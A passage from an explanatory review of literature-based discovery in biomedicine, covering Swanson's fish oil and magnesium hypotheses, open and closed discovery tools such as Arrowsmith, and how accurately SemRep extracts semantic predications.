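At each stage, a person chose what to search next. Lindsay and Gordon later conceded that the counts would have justified searching scleroderma as well as blood, because scleroderma also appeared very often in the Raynaud's records. Someone who knew about fish oil had an obvious reason to prefer blood. The replication shows that the word counts could lead to fish oil, but not that a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have taken that route.

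Gordon and Lindsay also drew a general rule from this one case. They recommended choosing B terms by plain frequency, because a subject that comes up often is clearly important to the disease. For A terms they preferred relative frequency, the share of a term's records that fall within the B literature (the reversed confidence from the example). A term that is rare elsewhere but concentrated in the B literature might be something that specialists in C had overlooked.

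In a 1999 study, Lindsay and Gordon tested the rule on migraine, and the first half worked fairly well. They downloaded 1,081 migraine records from 1986 to 1988 and looked for 12 B terms, Swanson's eleven plus vasospasm (the sudden narrowing of a blood vessel). Ten ranked in the top few dozen by at least one measure, but hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen) and inflammation did not.

But the useful terms did not stand out from the rest. After the obviously useless ones were removed, the study's combined list of leading B terms still had more than 100 entries, including pregnancy, sleepwalking and Tourette's. Lindsay and Gordon had also set the minimum frequencies largely to keep the lists to a manageable two or three thousand phrases, so whether a rare term made the lists depended partly on how much they were willing to read.

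For the second half of the search, the researchers used only the 12 B terms that they already knew led to magnesium, rather than the whole list. Even these produced 3,159 candidates. Of those, 260 were prominent in at least eight of the 12 literatures, and 57 of the 260 appeared with migraine in seven records or fewer. A medical student then merged synonyms among the 57 and removed terms unrelated to migraine. Magnesium was not among the remaining terms.

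The student's notes show how little information the program had about its candidates. One was thrombin, which researchers used to make platelets clump in experiments. Another was potassium chloride, which can set off spreading depression, and the student suspected that it ranked highly only because laboratories used it for that purpose. Both are real cases of the problem that strychnine illustrated in the example. A knowledgeable reader can reinterpret such candidates as things to block or avoid, as the student did for several, but the program listed them as possible remedies like any others.

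The relative-frequency rule failed, and was generally the worst of the study's four measures at picking out magnesium from a single B literature. This is probably because the formula gives rarer terms higher scores, and magnesium is common throughout medicine, whereas fish oil was rare. Lindsay and Gordon then pooled the relative-frequency results from all 12 literatures and kept terms that were prominent in at least five. This gave 230 candidates, 100 of which appeared with migraine in seven records or fewer, and magnesium was one of them.

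The result is useful because it suggests that weak signals from several literatures can add up. But it came from a second attempt at a known answer, using B terms already known to work, and the limit of seven shared records was exactly the number that magnesium had. Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, in *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery*, accuse Lindsay and Gordon of removing high-ranking B terms because they knew these would not lead to magnesium. Lindsay and Gordon's study describes less suspicious removals, such as "double blind" and "classic migraine", which almost anyone would have discarded. Foreknowledge influenced the choice of the 12 B terms more than it influenced the removals.

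### Counting concepts

A program that counts words splits the evidence for a concept among its synonyms. In the migraine records, "spreading cortical depression" had 16 mentions and ranked ninth among three-word phrases, while "cortical spreading depression," which means the same thing, had five and ranked 117th. Lindsay and Gordon combined the counts by hand, which works for a dozen terms that someone is already tracking but not for thousands.

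In 2001, Marc Weeber and colleagues used a program called MetaMap to map the text to UMLS concepts, so that different names for the same concept contribute to a single count. The user can also restrict B terms to bodily functions and A terms to substances, which replaces much hand-picking with a few decisions at the start. Weeber's team repeated some of Swanson's discoveries with this approach.

A few decisions are easier to inspect than several hundred, and other people can apply them to a new disease. Those decisions can still depend on already knowing the answer, though. Someone trying to rediscover fish oil knows to select a type that includes fats, which makes the list much shorter, but a researcher studying a new disease doesn't know whether the answer will be a fat, a hormone or a change of climate.

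BITOLA, which Dimitar Hristovski and colleagues introduced in the same year, used MeSH headings as its B terms and found the links between them with association rules. Since indexers assign the headings after looking at the paper, this avoids many of the errors of automatic mapping. But a substance or idea without its own heading can't appear in the results, however many papers discuss it.

In 2004 Padmini Srinivasan summarised each topic as a profile, a list of MeSH headings weighted by their importance to it. Her system, Manjal, grouped its results by semantic type and ranked them within each group, so that genes and symptoms did not push a promising drug down the list. According to Su and Zhou (2009), Manjal replicated most of Swanson and Smalheiser's discoveries.

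LitLinker, by Wanda Pratt and Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz, tried to remove uninteresting connections automatically. It filtered out very general terms, such as "medicine" and "disease" (examples from Liu and Fu's *Literature-based knowledge discovery*, 2012), and the starting term's parents, grandparents, children and siblings in the UMLS. A search starting from migraine would therefore not report that migraine is related to headache. But it could also miss a treatment that works for a sibling disorder, even though sibling disorders are one of the more sensible places to look for treatments.

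Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt also worked on a weakness of counting links. Average minimum weight, one of the measures in Thilakaratne and colleagues' list, scores each path from C to A by its weaker link, then averages these scores. In the example, the disorder's link to potassium loss has a mutual information of 3.3 and taurine's has 3.6, so that path scores 3.3. A strong association on one side therefore can't make up for a weak one on the other. But the average ignores the number of paths, and combining the measure with the number of linking terms reportedly worked better.

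### Why similar answers come first

Gordon and Dumais tried to skip the search through B terms altogether. They used latent semantic indexing, a method from information retrieval that places terms close together if they appear in similar records. It starts from a large table D, with a row for each term and a column for each record, and factors it into three smaller tables:

D ≈ T × M × Rᵀ

T describes the terms, R describes the records, and M gives the importance of each of the k dimensions that the method keeps. With k = 100, every term becomes a list of 100 numbers. The similarity of two terms is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and around 0 if the terms are unrelated. If taurine often appears with muscle spasm, and muscle spasm often appears with the disorder, taurine and the disorder can have similar lists even though no record contains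 both and nobody has named muscle spasm as the B term.

They began by looking for B terms in 560 records on Raynaud's. Of the 136 terms closest to "Raynaud's", 57 were also among the 136 that Gordon and Lindsay had found by simple counting. The overlap was greatest at the top, where nine of the ten closest terms were on both lists. The more elaborate mathematics therefore produced many of the same B terms as the word counts, and it shared some of their weaknesses. The two-word phrase closest to "Raynaud's" was "double blind", which describes how researchers run trials and has nothing to do with the disease.

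The search for A terms went worse. Gordon and Dumais made the task easier by applying the method to 809 records on blood viscosity, the bridge that Swanson had already found. Even so, fish oil ranked 1,961st in closeness to Raynaud's, with a cosine slightly below zero. Eicosapentaenoic acid, the active ingredient of fish oil, did better, ranking fifth among the possible causes or treatments that had never appeared with Raynaud's. But Gordon and Dumais had to pick out these candidates by hand, and the acid's cosine was only 0.016.

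They wondered whether the blood viscosity papers gave too narrow a view, so they repeated the search on 18,499 records from across MEDLINE. From the 1,000 closest terms that were new to the Raynaud's papers, they picked 37 possible causes and treatments, but fish oil was not among them. Most of the 37 were drugs for the heart and blood vessels, including several calcium channel blockers. Doctors had already tried nifedipine, another calcium channel blocker, for Raynaud's, so a pharmacologist could easily have thought of related drugs without a computer. The list also included methoxamine, which narrows blood vessels and would probably make the disease worse.

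We should expect this from a similarity ranking. Papers on drugs that widen or narrow blood vessels use much the same vocabulary as papers on Raynaud's. Papers on fish oil shared less of that vocabulary, which is part of the reason nobody had connected fish oil with the disease. Swanson was looking for literatures that fit together but had little contact, and a high similarity score often indicates contact. Counting linking terms has a milder form of the same bias, since two subjects that share dozens of B terms usually belong to neighbouring specialties.

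Thilakaratne and colleagues therefore warn that systems relying on similarity tend to make only incremental discoveries. These can still be useful, since a close relative of a known treatment is easier to believe in and to test, and might have fewer side effects. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help, because most of the terms furthest from Raynaud's have nothing to do with it. Fish oil would be somewhere in a long list of irrelevant terms, and a reader would have no particular reason to pick it out.

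## What does closed discovery take for granted?

Closed discovery starts from a pair of concepts that a researcher already suspects are linked, and looks for B terms that could connect them. For example, a researcher who suspects that fish oil might help Raynaud's disease needs a reason to think the idea is worth pursuing, and doesn't have to find fish oil in a list of thousands of substances. Swanson and colleagues note that the names "open" and "closed" come from Weeber's work in 2001. Swanson had by then been doing both kinds of search for years.

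### The two-node search

The best-known program for closed discovery is the two-node search in Arrowsmith. The user enters two PubMed searches, one for each literature. The program finds every word and short phrase that appears in titles from both literatures, removes the stop words and lists the rest as B terms. When the user picks a term, the program displays the titles containing A and B beside the titles containing B and C. The user then judges whether the titles suggest a connection worth following up in the papers.

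Smalheiser, Torvik and colleagues (2006), in *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*, give the example of retinal detachment and aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery. Only one paper in MEDLINE had both conditions in its title, but the titles mentioning one condition shared 741 terms with the titles mentioning the other. The user kept only the terms for diseases and syndromes, and picked out Ehlers–Danlos syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. The titles confirmed that both conditions occur in people with the syndrome.

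The user in this search wanted a list of diseases (B) that feature both conditions, and was not proposing that a detached retina affects the aorta. Swanson, Smalheiser and a colleague had earlier used the same approach to list viruses (B) that researchers had studied separately for virulence (A) and for stability (C), since a virus with both properties might make a biological weapon.

More often the user cares about the link from A to C and has to find the few B terms that support it. Swanson and colleagues rebuilt the list for magnesium and migraine from papers published before 1988. It had 1,410 terms, and 43 of them, about 3%, pointed to one of Swanson's eleven connections. To move those terms up the list, they gave each B term a weight based on the MeSH headings that the papers on the two sides had in common:

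weight = 100 × shared headings / (AB records × BC records)

As an invented example, suppose that "ischemia", a shortage of blood supply, appears in three magnesium papers and four migraine papers, and that the two groups share six headings. The weight is 100 × 6/12 = 50. If the magnesium papers were about the heart and the migraine papers about the brain, they would share fewer headings and the term would rank lower. This is sensible, because the two groups would be using the same word for different problems.

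The 562 terms with a weight above zero included 36 of the 43 useful ones, and the other 848 included only seven. A user could therefore discard more than half the list and lose about a sixth of the useful terms. Swanson and colleagues called their results suggestive rather than definitive, because they had tried the method only on magnesium and migraine.

### Ranking B terms by relevance

The Arrowsmith team tried several signs that a B term might be useful: whether it appears in more than one paper on each side, whether it belongs to a recognised semantic category, how many subject headings the two groups of papers share, and how much the papers on the term concentrate on a few subjects. Torvik and Smalheiser (2007) later combined eight features of each B term in one model, in *A quantitative model for linking two disparate sets of articles in MEDLINE*.

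The model is a logistic regression, which turns the features into a probability that the term is relevant:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₈x₈))

Each x is one of the features, and each b is a weight that Torvik and Smalheiser estimated from terms that people had already judged. These people were field testers, mostly from neuroscience laboratories, who ran searches for their own work and marked the B terms they found relevant. *The Place of Literature-Based Discovery in Contemporary Scientific Practice* (Smalheiser and Torvik, 2008) reports six searches in this collection.

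Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of how many terms on the list are relevant. Dividing this estimate by the length of the list gives a score called pR. If an estimated 400 of 1,250 B terms were relevant, pR would be 0.32. Smalheiser (2014), in *new Arrowsmith one-node search tool is live*, advises users that a pR below 0.1 is probably no better than chance and that one above 0.3 is reasonably high.

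A pR of 0.32 is an estimate that a searcher would mark 32% of B terms as relevant, not a 32% chance that A affects C. The testers who marked terms were often not looking for a new hypothesis. Smalheiser and Torvik explain that marking terms became fairly easy once they stopped insisting on untested hypotheses. For example, a tester comparing two diseases could mark the operations that surgeons perform for both.

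They also write that LBD models the scientific literature, not nature, so people should not judge its predictions by whether they turn out to be true. This is consistent with how they built the score, but it limits how researchers can use the score. A high pR is a good reason to read about one pair of subjects before another, but it is much weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right. Estrogen and Alzheimer's disease might well have scored high in 1995, since researchers had many biologically plausible connections to find, yet the later trial found more dementia among women who took the hormones.

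### Why start from a pair?

Smalheiser came to prefer the two-node search because he thought scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test and need help choosing among them. A laboratory that has five ideas but can run only one experiment this year would probably benefit more from comparing them than from receiving 3,000 new candidates. But Swanson had no candidate in mind when he started on migraine, and someone looking for a treatment for a neglected disease may not have one either.

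In 2014 Smalheiser's group released a new one-node search for such users, built from a series of two-node searches. The user enters a problem, such as Huntington's disease, and chooses a branch of MeSH to search. One branch contains about twenty classes of drugs, grouped by how they work at the molecular level. The program runs a two-node search between Huntington's disease and each class, then reports the pR for each pair and the number of papers that already mention both. Smalheiser recommends looking for a class with a high pR and very few such papers. The user can then repeat the search on narrower headings. Users can also type in a list of candidates instead of choosing a branch.

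This design improves on a single ranked list of A terms by giving the user a list of B terms to read for each candidate. But it turns open discovery into a choice among candidates that the user has already more or less specified. Someone who searched those twenty drug classes for a Raynaud's remedy would not find fish oil, because it isn't one of them. The user has to guess roughly where the answer is, and the table of results looks normal even if the guess is wrong.

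### Three meanings of "closed"

The phrase "closed-discovery assumption" has no settled meaning in the LBD literature. "Closed" could refer to any of three limits, only one of which is specific to closed discovery.

Most literally, closed discovery takes for granted that the user supplies both ends of the link. This separates it from open discovery, and it is also true of the later neural versions. It excludes any A that the user did not think of. A search on fish oil and Raynaud's disease may turn up good reasons to try fish oil, but it doesn't compare fish oil with other treatments, so the user could end up with a sound argument for fish oil even if another treatment works better.

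"Closed" can also mean that every concept must come from a fixed list. Open discovery has the same limit, because it too relies on MeSH headings, UMLS concepts or the words that remain after filtering. When the Arrowsmith team used UMLS categories to filter B terms, they had to add two separate word lists because the UMLS covered the names of brain structures, genes and proteins so poorly. Arrowsmith's own B terms are less restricted, since any title word can be one, but authors in both literatures still have to use the same word. Adding entries fills in missing names, but it doesn't help with an idea that nobody has named yet. It also doesn't help with a condition such as "only in patients whose attacks start in the cold", because that qualifies a link and isn't a concept at either end of it.

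Finally, closed discovery, like open discovery, assumes that the parts of the answer are already in print, so it cannot find anything that requires a new observation. If nobody had measured the blood viscosity of Raynaud's patients, Swanson could not have used it to reach fish oil. A reader might still have noticed that the measurement was missing.

A problem can satisfy all three conditions and still be too hard for a search program. In his chapter for Bruza and Weeber's book, Swanson gives the example of Walter Sutton, who in 1903 connected Mendel's experiments on peas with microscope observations of chromosomes. Mendel had inferred that paired traits separate in the seeds and pollen and recombine at random in the next generation. Sutton noticed that paired chromosomes also separate when reproductive cells form, and proposed that each pair of traits goes with a pair of chromosomes, which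 would explain Mendel's ratios.

A program given both subjects, all the important terms and all the relevant papers might have listed "fertilisation" as a shared term. But Sutton's contribution was to see that two processes follow the same pattern, which no B term expresses. Swanson thought that once Sutton had read Mendel's paper, "even a supercomputer of today would have been of little use" to him.

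### Does a link from A to C follow?

Association isn't transitive, so the ABC model's inference isn't logically valid, even though it looks like a syllogism. With a transitive relation such as "taller than", if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A must be taller than C. But A can be positively correlated with B, and B with C, even when A and C are negatively correlated.

Let r_AB be the correlation between A and B, and r_BC the correlation between B and C, both measured in one population. The correlation between A and C can then be anything in the range

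r_AB × r_BC ± √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²))

If both known correlations are 0.5, this is 0.25 ± 0.75, so r_AC can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, and 0.5 is the cosine of 60°. If A and C are each 60° from B, the angle between them can be anything from 0°, where the cosine is 1, to 120°, where it is −0.5.

A simple case produces the lower limit. Suppose the members of a sports club exercise only by running and swimming, their running and swimming times vary by the same amount, and members who run more tend to swim less, with a correlation of −0.5. Running time (A) and swimming time (C) then each have a correlation of 0.5 with total exercise time (B). Someone who knew only those two correlations could wrongly infer that members who run more also swim more.

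If A correlates positively with B, and B with C, the correlation between A and C has to be positive only when r_AB² + r_BC² is greater than 1. If the two correlations are equal, each must be above about 0.71, which is high for a relationship between, say, diet and a blood measurement. If A is related to C only through B, the correlation between A and C is the product of the other two. When both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and A accounts for only about 6% of the variation in C. A chain can therefore be correct and still lead to a treatment with too little effect to matter.

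In practice LBD's inference is even weaker, because the A–B and B–C papers usually come from different populations. One paper may describe how fish oil changed the blood of healthy volunteers, while another describes the blood of Raynaud's patients. The formula then puts no limit on the correlation between A and C among the patients, since fish oil might affect their blood differently. A reader needs some other reason to think that the first result also holds for the patients.

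Swanson was aware of the objection. In the same chapter, he warned readers not to be misled by the resemblance to a syllogism and said that the key word was "suggestive". He and Smalheiser had already said in 1996 that two papers forming an A–B–C chain give a reader who understands both something worth thinking about, but not a proof.

The rule generates hypotheses, so it can be useful even though some of them will be false. But the pairs it picks out must be more likely to be worth studying than other pairs. This is harder to show, because a program can find shared terms for almost any two sets of papers.

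A long list of shared terms (a B list) is not evidence of a meaningful connection between two literatures. Swanson and colleagues found this when they compared the magnesium and migraine literatures with sets of papers that were matched in size but had no subject in common. They assembled some of these sets by searching for neutral title words such as "standard" and "balance". The unrelated pairs had B lists about three times as long, probably because a random set of papers covers many subjects and so uses a wider vocabulary than specialists writing on one subject.

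Torvik and Smalheiser's score deals with part of this problem because it depends on the share of promising terms, not their number. Still, a set of papers with no common subject is easy to tell apart from a real literature. A user who wants to know whether magnesium matters in migraine would learn more by comparing magnesium with another mineral, or migraine with a disease that magnesium is known not to affect.

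### Easier to check, and easier to believe

A closed search leaves the user with a manageable amount of reading. Smalheiser and Torvik ran one on microRNAs, small RNA molecules that regulate genes, and Alu elements, sequences repeated many times in human DNA. There were 970 papers on microRNAs, 2,945 on Alu elements, and none on both. The program found and ranked 1,428 shared terms in less than a minute, and they needed about half an hour to examine the top 100. The open search in the earlier example produced 150,000 pairs of terms, which would take more than a year to read through.

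A closed search also allows a limited negative conclusion, since a specialist can read the list and judge that none of the B terms is good support for this A. When an open search finds nothing, the user can't tell whether there was no answer or whether a filter removed it.

For the same reason, test cases are easier to make for closed discovery than for open discovery. Smalheiser and Torvik point out that other groups working on open discovery had only fish oil and magnesium to test their programs on. For closed discovery, they took 20 questions from a 2005 text-retrieval competition about the roles of particular genes in diseases or biological processes. The judges had already marked the papers that answered each question. Smalheiser and Torvik treated the gene as A and the disease or process as C, then removed every paper that mentioned both. They counted informative words from the titles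 of the marked papers as the correct B terms and could then check whether a program ranked those words highly. A comparable test for open discovery would need a list of all the good A terms for a problem, which nobody has.

One drawback of starting with a pair of concepts is that the user usually has some belief that they are linked. A search for B terms then mostly turns up possible arguments for the link. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* (Sang, Yang and colleagues, 2015) follows Weeber in describing closed discovery as testing a hypothesis, which is too generous because a test must be able to count against the hypothesis.

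A long list of B terms also offers many places to find such arguments. Suppose that A has no effect on C, but one B term in 200 looks convincing by accident. A list of 1,428 terms would then contain about seven convincing but worthless connections. The relevance model would probably move them towards the top, because Torvik and Smalheiser fitted it to terms that people had found relevant. A user hoping to find support would then have about seven reasons to believe, wrongly, that A affects C.

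Smalheiser and Torvik's search shows both the risk and a way around it. When they looked for further connections between microRNAs and Alu sequences, they already had evidence that some microRNAs target messenger RNAs containing Alu sequences. One link they report is that microRNA precursors and Alu sequences both fold into hairpin shapes, which is a fairly loose similarity. They also noted evidence against a connection, since certain proteins that bind Alu RNA had not turned up in any microRNA pathway. Their most interesting find was one they had not been looking for, a neglected series of papers suggesting that RNA copied from Alu elements may itself suppress messenger RNAs that contain a matching Alu sequence.

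Swanson and Smalheiser's search on indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease is a stronger example, because they started with a drug that seemed to protect patients and found a reason to be cautious about it. A closed search can therefore turn up evidence against a hypothesis, but the ranking doesn't separate it from evidence in favor, so the user has to look for it among the B terms.

The most basic precaution is to look for papers that already mention both A and C. The Arrowsmith team told its field testers to find and analyse these papers before starting on indirect links, but as far as the team knew, no tester ever did. A user who skips this step can build an elaborate indirect case for a treatment that a clinical trial has already shown to be useless.

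Another precaution is to repeat the search with a decoy. Someone investigating fish oil and Raynaud's disease could also search for connections between Raynaud's and olive oil, the placebo in the Albany trial, then ask a colleague to judge both sets of connections with the names of the oils hidden. If the colleague found the connections for olive oil just as convincing, the B terms for fish oil would be poor evidence that it is linked to Raynaud's.

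## Did it help to extract what papers say, instead of counting words?

Programs based on co-occurrence can't distinguish a cause from a cure, so someone has to read the papers to find out how the linked concepts are related. In 2006, Hristovski, Friedman and colleagues pointed out in *Exploiting Semantic Relations for Literature-Based Discovery* that Swanson and everyone who had since replicated his discovery had left this step to the reader. They wanted software to do it using semantic predications, which are statements such as "fish oil INHIBITS platelet aggregation".

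With statements like these, a program could reject strychnine as a treatment for muscle spasm on its own. It could also distinguish a trial in which magnesium relieved migraine from one in which it made no difference. How much of this works in practice depends on how well the program extracts the statements.

### From a sentence to a predication

Most of this work has relied on SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine. It uses hand-written rules and doesn't learn from examples. Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues (2020), in *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, illustrate it with a sentence from veterinary medicine: "Cystitis, urethritis and pyelonephritis in cattle most commonly result from ascending urinary tract infection". SemRep handles it roughly as follows:

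1. It splits the sentence into short phrases, starting a new one at each verb, preposition or conjunction.
2. MetaMap, the program that Weeber's team used, matches the noun phrases to UMLS concepts. Urinary tract infection and pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) both have the type "disease or syndrome".
3. SemRep looks for words that signal a relation, using 1,366 rules. One rule is that the verb "result" with "from" signals CAUSES, and that the cause follows "from".
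4. It fills in the subject and object. Urinary tract infection becomes the subject, although it comes last in the sentence.
5. It checks the result against a list of 7,398 permitted combinations of types and relations. A disease can cause a disease, so the statement passes.

SemRep outputs "urinary tract infection CAUSES pyelonephritis". Since "and" joins pyelonephritis to cystitis and urethritis, SemRep adds the same statement for those two conditions. Co-occurrence would produce ten pairs from the five concepts in this sentence and give no direction for any of them.

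SemRep also checks for negation. From a sentence reporting that the chemical safrole did not alter cell proliferation, it produces "safrole NEG_AFFECTS cell proliferation". It has to ignore phrases such as "not only", which contain a negative word but don't negate anything. Negation is harder to detect when the negative word is attached to one of the concepts, as in "neither drug relieved the pain". *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature* describes a method for rating how firmly a sentence asserts a SemRep predication. It reports that an earlier version of the method did well on certainty but less well on negation, and handled cases like the drug example badly.

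The library runs SemRep on PubMed and publishes the results as a database, SemMedDB. By June 2019, SemMedDB held about 98 million predications from more than 29 million abstracts, or three to four per abstract. Developers can therefore build a discovery program without writing software to analyse sentences.

### How often the extraction is right

SemRep's precision is the share of its statements that are correct, and its recall is the share of the correct statements that it finds. Kilicoglu and colleagues tested it on 500 sentences in which people had marked 1,371 predications. When they required exact matches, precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.34. They consider a more relaxed count fairer, because it accepts interchangeable concepts and allows for mistakes in the marking. Under that count, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.42, so about three in ten of SemRep's statements were still wrong,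 and it missed more than half of the correct ones.

Concept recognition caused the largest share of errors, 26.9%. The UMLS lists "influenza" as a name for the influenza vaccine as well as the disease, and "best" as a name for an inherited eye disorder. SemRep's developers block these two and hundreds of other misleading names, but nobody can foresee them all.

In a second test, on 500 abstracts about chemicals that cause diseases, precision rose to 0.90 and recall fell to 0.24. The precision figure is slightly overstated, because a statement counted as an error only if it contradicted a marked relationship or linked two marked concepts that had no marked relationship. Many mistakes in recognising concepts would therefore not have lowered the score. Recall was low partly because SemRep processes one sentence at a time, and more than a quarter of the relationships in these abstracts ran across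 sentences.

Low recall matters less for facts that many papers report. If SemRep has a 42% chance of extracting a fact from any one sentence, and five sentences report it independently, the chance of missing it every time is 0.58⁵, or about 7%. But LBD is often used to find facts that only one or two papers report, and SemRep has a 58% chance of missing a fact that appears in a single sentence.

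### Discovery patterns

Hristovski and colleagues used extracted statements in what they called discovery patterns, which are sets of conditions that a new link has to meet. Their first pattern is the one that Swanson had followed in the fish oil case:

- Disease C goes with a change in B, for example an increase.
- Substance A causes the opposite change in B.
- No paper reports that A treats C.

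If all three conditions hold, A may treat C. The table applies the first two to candidates that co-occurrence would admit, including strychnine from the invented muscle disorder example and methoxamine from Gordon and Dumais's list for Raynaud's.

| Candidate | Change in the disease | Effect of the candidate | Result under the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil | Blood viscosity is high | Lowers it | Keep |
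| Methoxamine | Blood vessels narrow | Narrows them | Reject |
| Strychnine | Muscles go into spasm | Causes spasms | Reject |
| A drug that left viscosity unchanged in a trial | Blood viscosity is high | None | Reject |

To try the pattern on real papers, Hristovski and colleagues started from Raynaud's in BITOLA, their co-occurrence program. Among 230 concepts from physiology, blood viscosity ranked eighth and platelet aggregation seventeenth. They then ran the relevant records through BioMedLEE, another language program, because it could extract whether something went up or down. It found five statements that linked Raynaud's with increased blood viscosity, and several in which eicosapentaenoic acid, the active ingredient of fish oil, reduced viscosity.

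This shows that software can extract the directions Swanson had read for himself, but not that the pattern would have picked out fish oil. The researchers already knew the answer when they chose which B terms and which substance to follow up. They also did not measure how many false candidates the pattern removed or how many good ones it lost.

Their second pattern looks for another disease with the same change in B and borrows its treatments. They tried it on Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. BioMedLEE extracted 310 statements about changes in the disease from 5,511 records, and a clinician picked 35 interesting concepts from those statements. One was insulin, which is low in mice with a form of the disease. Insulin is also low in diabetes and is used to treat it, so the researchers proposed it as a treatment for Huntington's.

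This argument is looser than the first pattern. It would also support proposing a diabetes drug that slows the digestion of starch, although such a drug does nothing about the insulin shortage that the two diseases share. Proposing insulin avoids this problem because insulin replaces what is missing, but someone still has to show that the shortage contributes to the brain disease.

The third condition of the first pattern, the check for novelty, also depends on extraction. It is better in principle than deleting every A that papers mention together with C, a rule that would have made a program discard magnesium. For Huntington's, SemRep extracted 740 TREATS statements, although Hristovski and colleagues describe the disease as having no successful treatment. One came from a sentence reporting that coenzyme Q10 lowered patients' lactate levels, a change in a laboratory measurement that might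 not help anyone. A program that accepted this statement would discard coenzyme Q10 as an established treatment.

### Recovering Swanson's argument in detail

Swanson's fish oil paper contained more than three A–B–C chains, because each bridge rested on several smaller steps. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) tried to reconstruct these steps in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*. They treated predications as labelled arrows between concepts and joined them into subgraphs, small networks that keep related chains together.

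They attributed 19 associations to Swanson, including the three well-known bridges and 16 more detailed ones. Their method recovered all three bridges and 11 of the 16 detailed associations, or 14 of the 19 overall. This is a much fuller reconstruction of the hypothesis than the three shared terms researchers usually reduce it to.

However, Cameron and colleagues call the method semi-automatic, and they had to use structured background knowledge to fill gaps between statements in the papers. Such gaps are common because authors don't spell out what their readers know. A paper may report that eicosapentaenoic acid thins the blood without mentioning that fish oil contains the acid. Hristovski and colleagues made the link from the acid to fish oil themselves.

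The score of 14 therefore measures extraction and background knowledge together. The researchers could also compare their chains with Swanson's published argument. Someone working on a new disease would have no such guide to which gaps are worth filling, and filling every gap would bring back much of the noise that the predications were meant to remove.

### Six ways to define a link

Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015) provide the best evidence on whether extraction reduces that noise, in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*. They kept the search the same and changed only the rule for deciding when two concepts are linked. Three rules linked concepts that appeared together in the same abstract, sentence or title. The other three used language programs: SemRep; ReVerb, which looks for relations built around a verb; and the Stanford parser, which identifies grammatical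 relations such as subject and object.

The search itself is simple to write down. Let M be a table with a row and a column for every concept, where an entry is 1 if the row's concept and the column's concept are linked and 0 if they are not. Multiplying M by itself gives the number of two-step routes between each pair:

(M²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Mᵢₖ × Mₖⱼ

Here k runs over all the possible B concepts. The candidates are the pairs with at least one such route and no direct link.

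Preiss and colleagues generated candidates from papers published in 2000–2005 and compared them with 1,964,016 pairs that at least one of the three language programs first linked in papers from 2006–2010. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Rule for a link | Candidates | Share of the later pairs found | Candidates that appeared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same abstract | 14.6 billion | 39% | 1 in 19,150 |
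| Same sentence | 5.7 billion | 56% | 1 in 5,157 |
| Same title | 787 million | 71% | 1 in 565 |
| SemRep | 198 million | 65% | 1 in 156 |
| ReVerb | 92 million | 54% | 1 in 86 |
| Stanford parser | 74 million | 45% | 1 in 84 |

SemRep produced about a quarter as many candidates as title co-occurrence and still found 91% as many of the later pairs, which is a good tradeoff. But switching from abstracts to titles had already cut the candidates by a factor of more than 18 without any grammatical analysis, which supports Swanson's early decision to work from titles.

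The loosest rule, co-occurrence in an abstract, found the fewest later pairs because it also counts far more pairs as already linked, and the search deletes those. Two concepts that had once shared an abstract could not count as a discovery under this rule, even if no sentence had ever related them.

Preiss and colleagues also give each rule an F-measure, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R). They swap the usual meanings of precision and recall, but this doesn't affect F. They say the best language program is at least ten times better than the best co-occurrence rule. From their counts, it is about 6.6 times better on the pairs in the table and about 11 times better on a much smaller set of 4,106 pairs that all three language programs agreed on. The comparison also somewhat favours the language programs, because the list of correct answers came from those programs.

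Extraction leaves the user much less to read. With co-occurrence in abstracts, the median concept had 117,127 candidates, which would take about a year of full-time work to review at a minute each. With SemRep it had 1,734, which would take about 29 hours. At the average rate in the table, roughly 11 of those would turn up in later papers. Preiss and colleagues consider this amount tractable, and it is for a user motivated enough to spend that time.

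The table M records only that a link exists, with both "raises" and "lowers" entered as 1, so none of this improvement came from knowing whether A raises or lowers B. A similar search described in *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?* (Preiss, 2019) also ignores the relation when it joins the two links, although it removes negated links beforehand. The 2015 results therefore support a stricter rule for what counts as a link, but they don't show how much a discovery pattern would add.

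Preiss and colleagues also checked whether the language programs could repeat seven earlier discoveries. SemRep linked all seven pairs, and the other two programs linked five each. One of the pairs ReVerb missed was fish oil and Raynaud's, probably because much of the information in MEDLINE is in titles, which seldom contain a verb.

SemRep's success with fish oil is less impressive than its score makes it look. At first, the only concepts joining fish oil to Raynaud's were "patient" and "volunteer helper". Blood viscosity appeared only after the researchers merged the UMLS entries for Raynaud's disease and Raynaud's phenomenon. It was the only one of Swanson's three linking concepts that SemRep found. The other links that looked useful were antimicrobial susceptibility, brain infarction and three names for aspirin.

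### Errors along a chain

An A–B–C chain needs two correct statements, so extraction errors compound. In an earlier test on relations expressed by nouns, such as "treatment of fracture with surgery", SemRep's precision was 0.75. If errors are independent, the chance that both statements in a chain are correct is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. With a third statement, it falls to 42%. At the broader test's precision of 0.69, the chances are 48% and 33%.

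Recall multiplies in the same way. If each link appears in only one sentence and SemRep extracts 42% of such statements, it finds both links only 18% of the time. Repetition in the literature improves both recall and precision, but less when the errors are systematic. For example, ten sentences that use the same misleading abbreviation can produce the same wrong statement ten times.

The novelty check probably raises the proportion of errors among the candidates, because it deletes links that are already in print, and true statements lead to such links more often than false ones do. For example, a program might confuse influenza with the influenza vaccine and extract "influenza vaccine CAUSES pneumonia" from papers about the disease. Links inferred from this false statement would tend to look new, because no researcher has had a reason to publish them. The remaining candidates may therefore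 contain more errors than a figure like 56% suggests.

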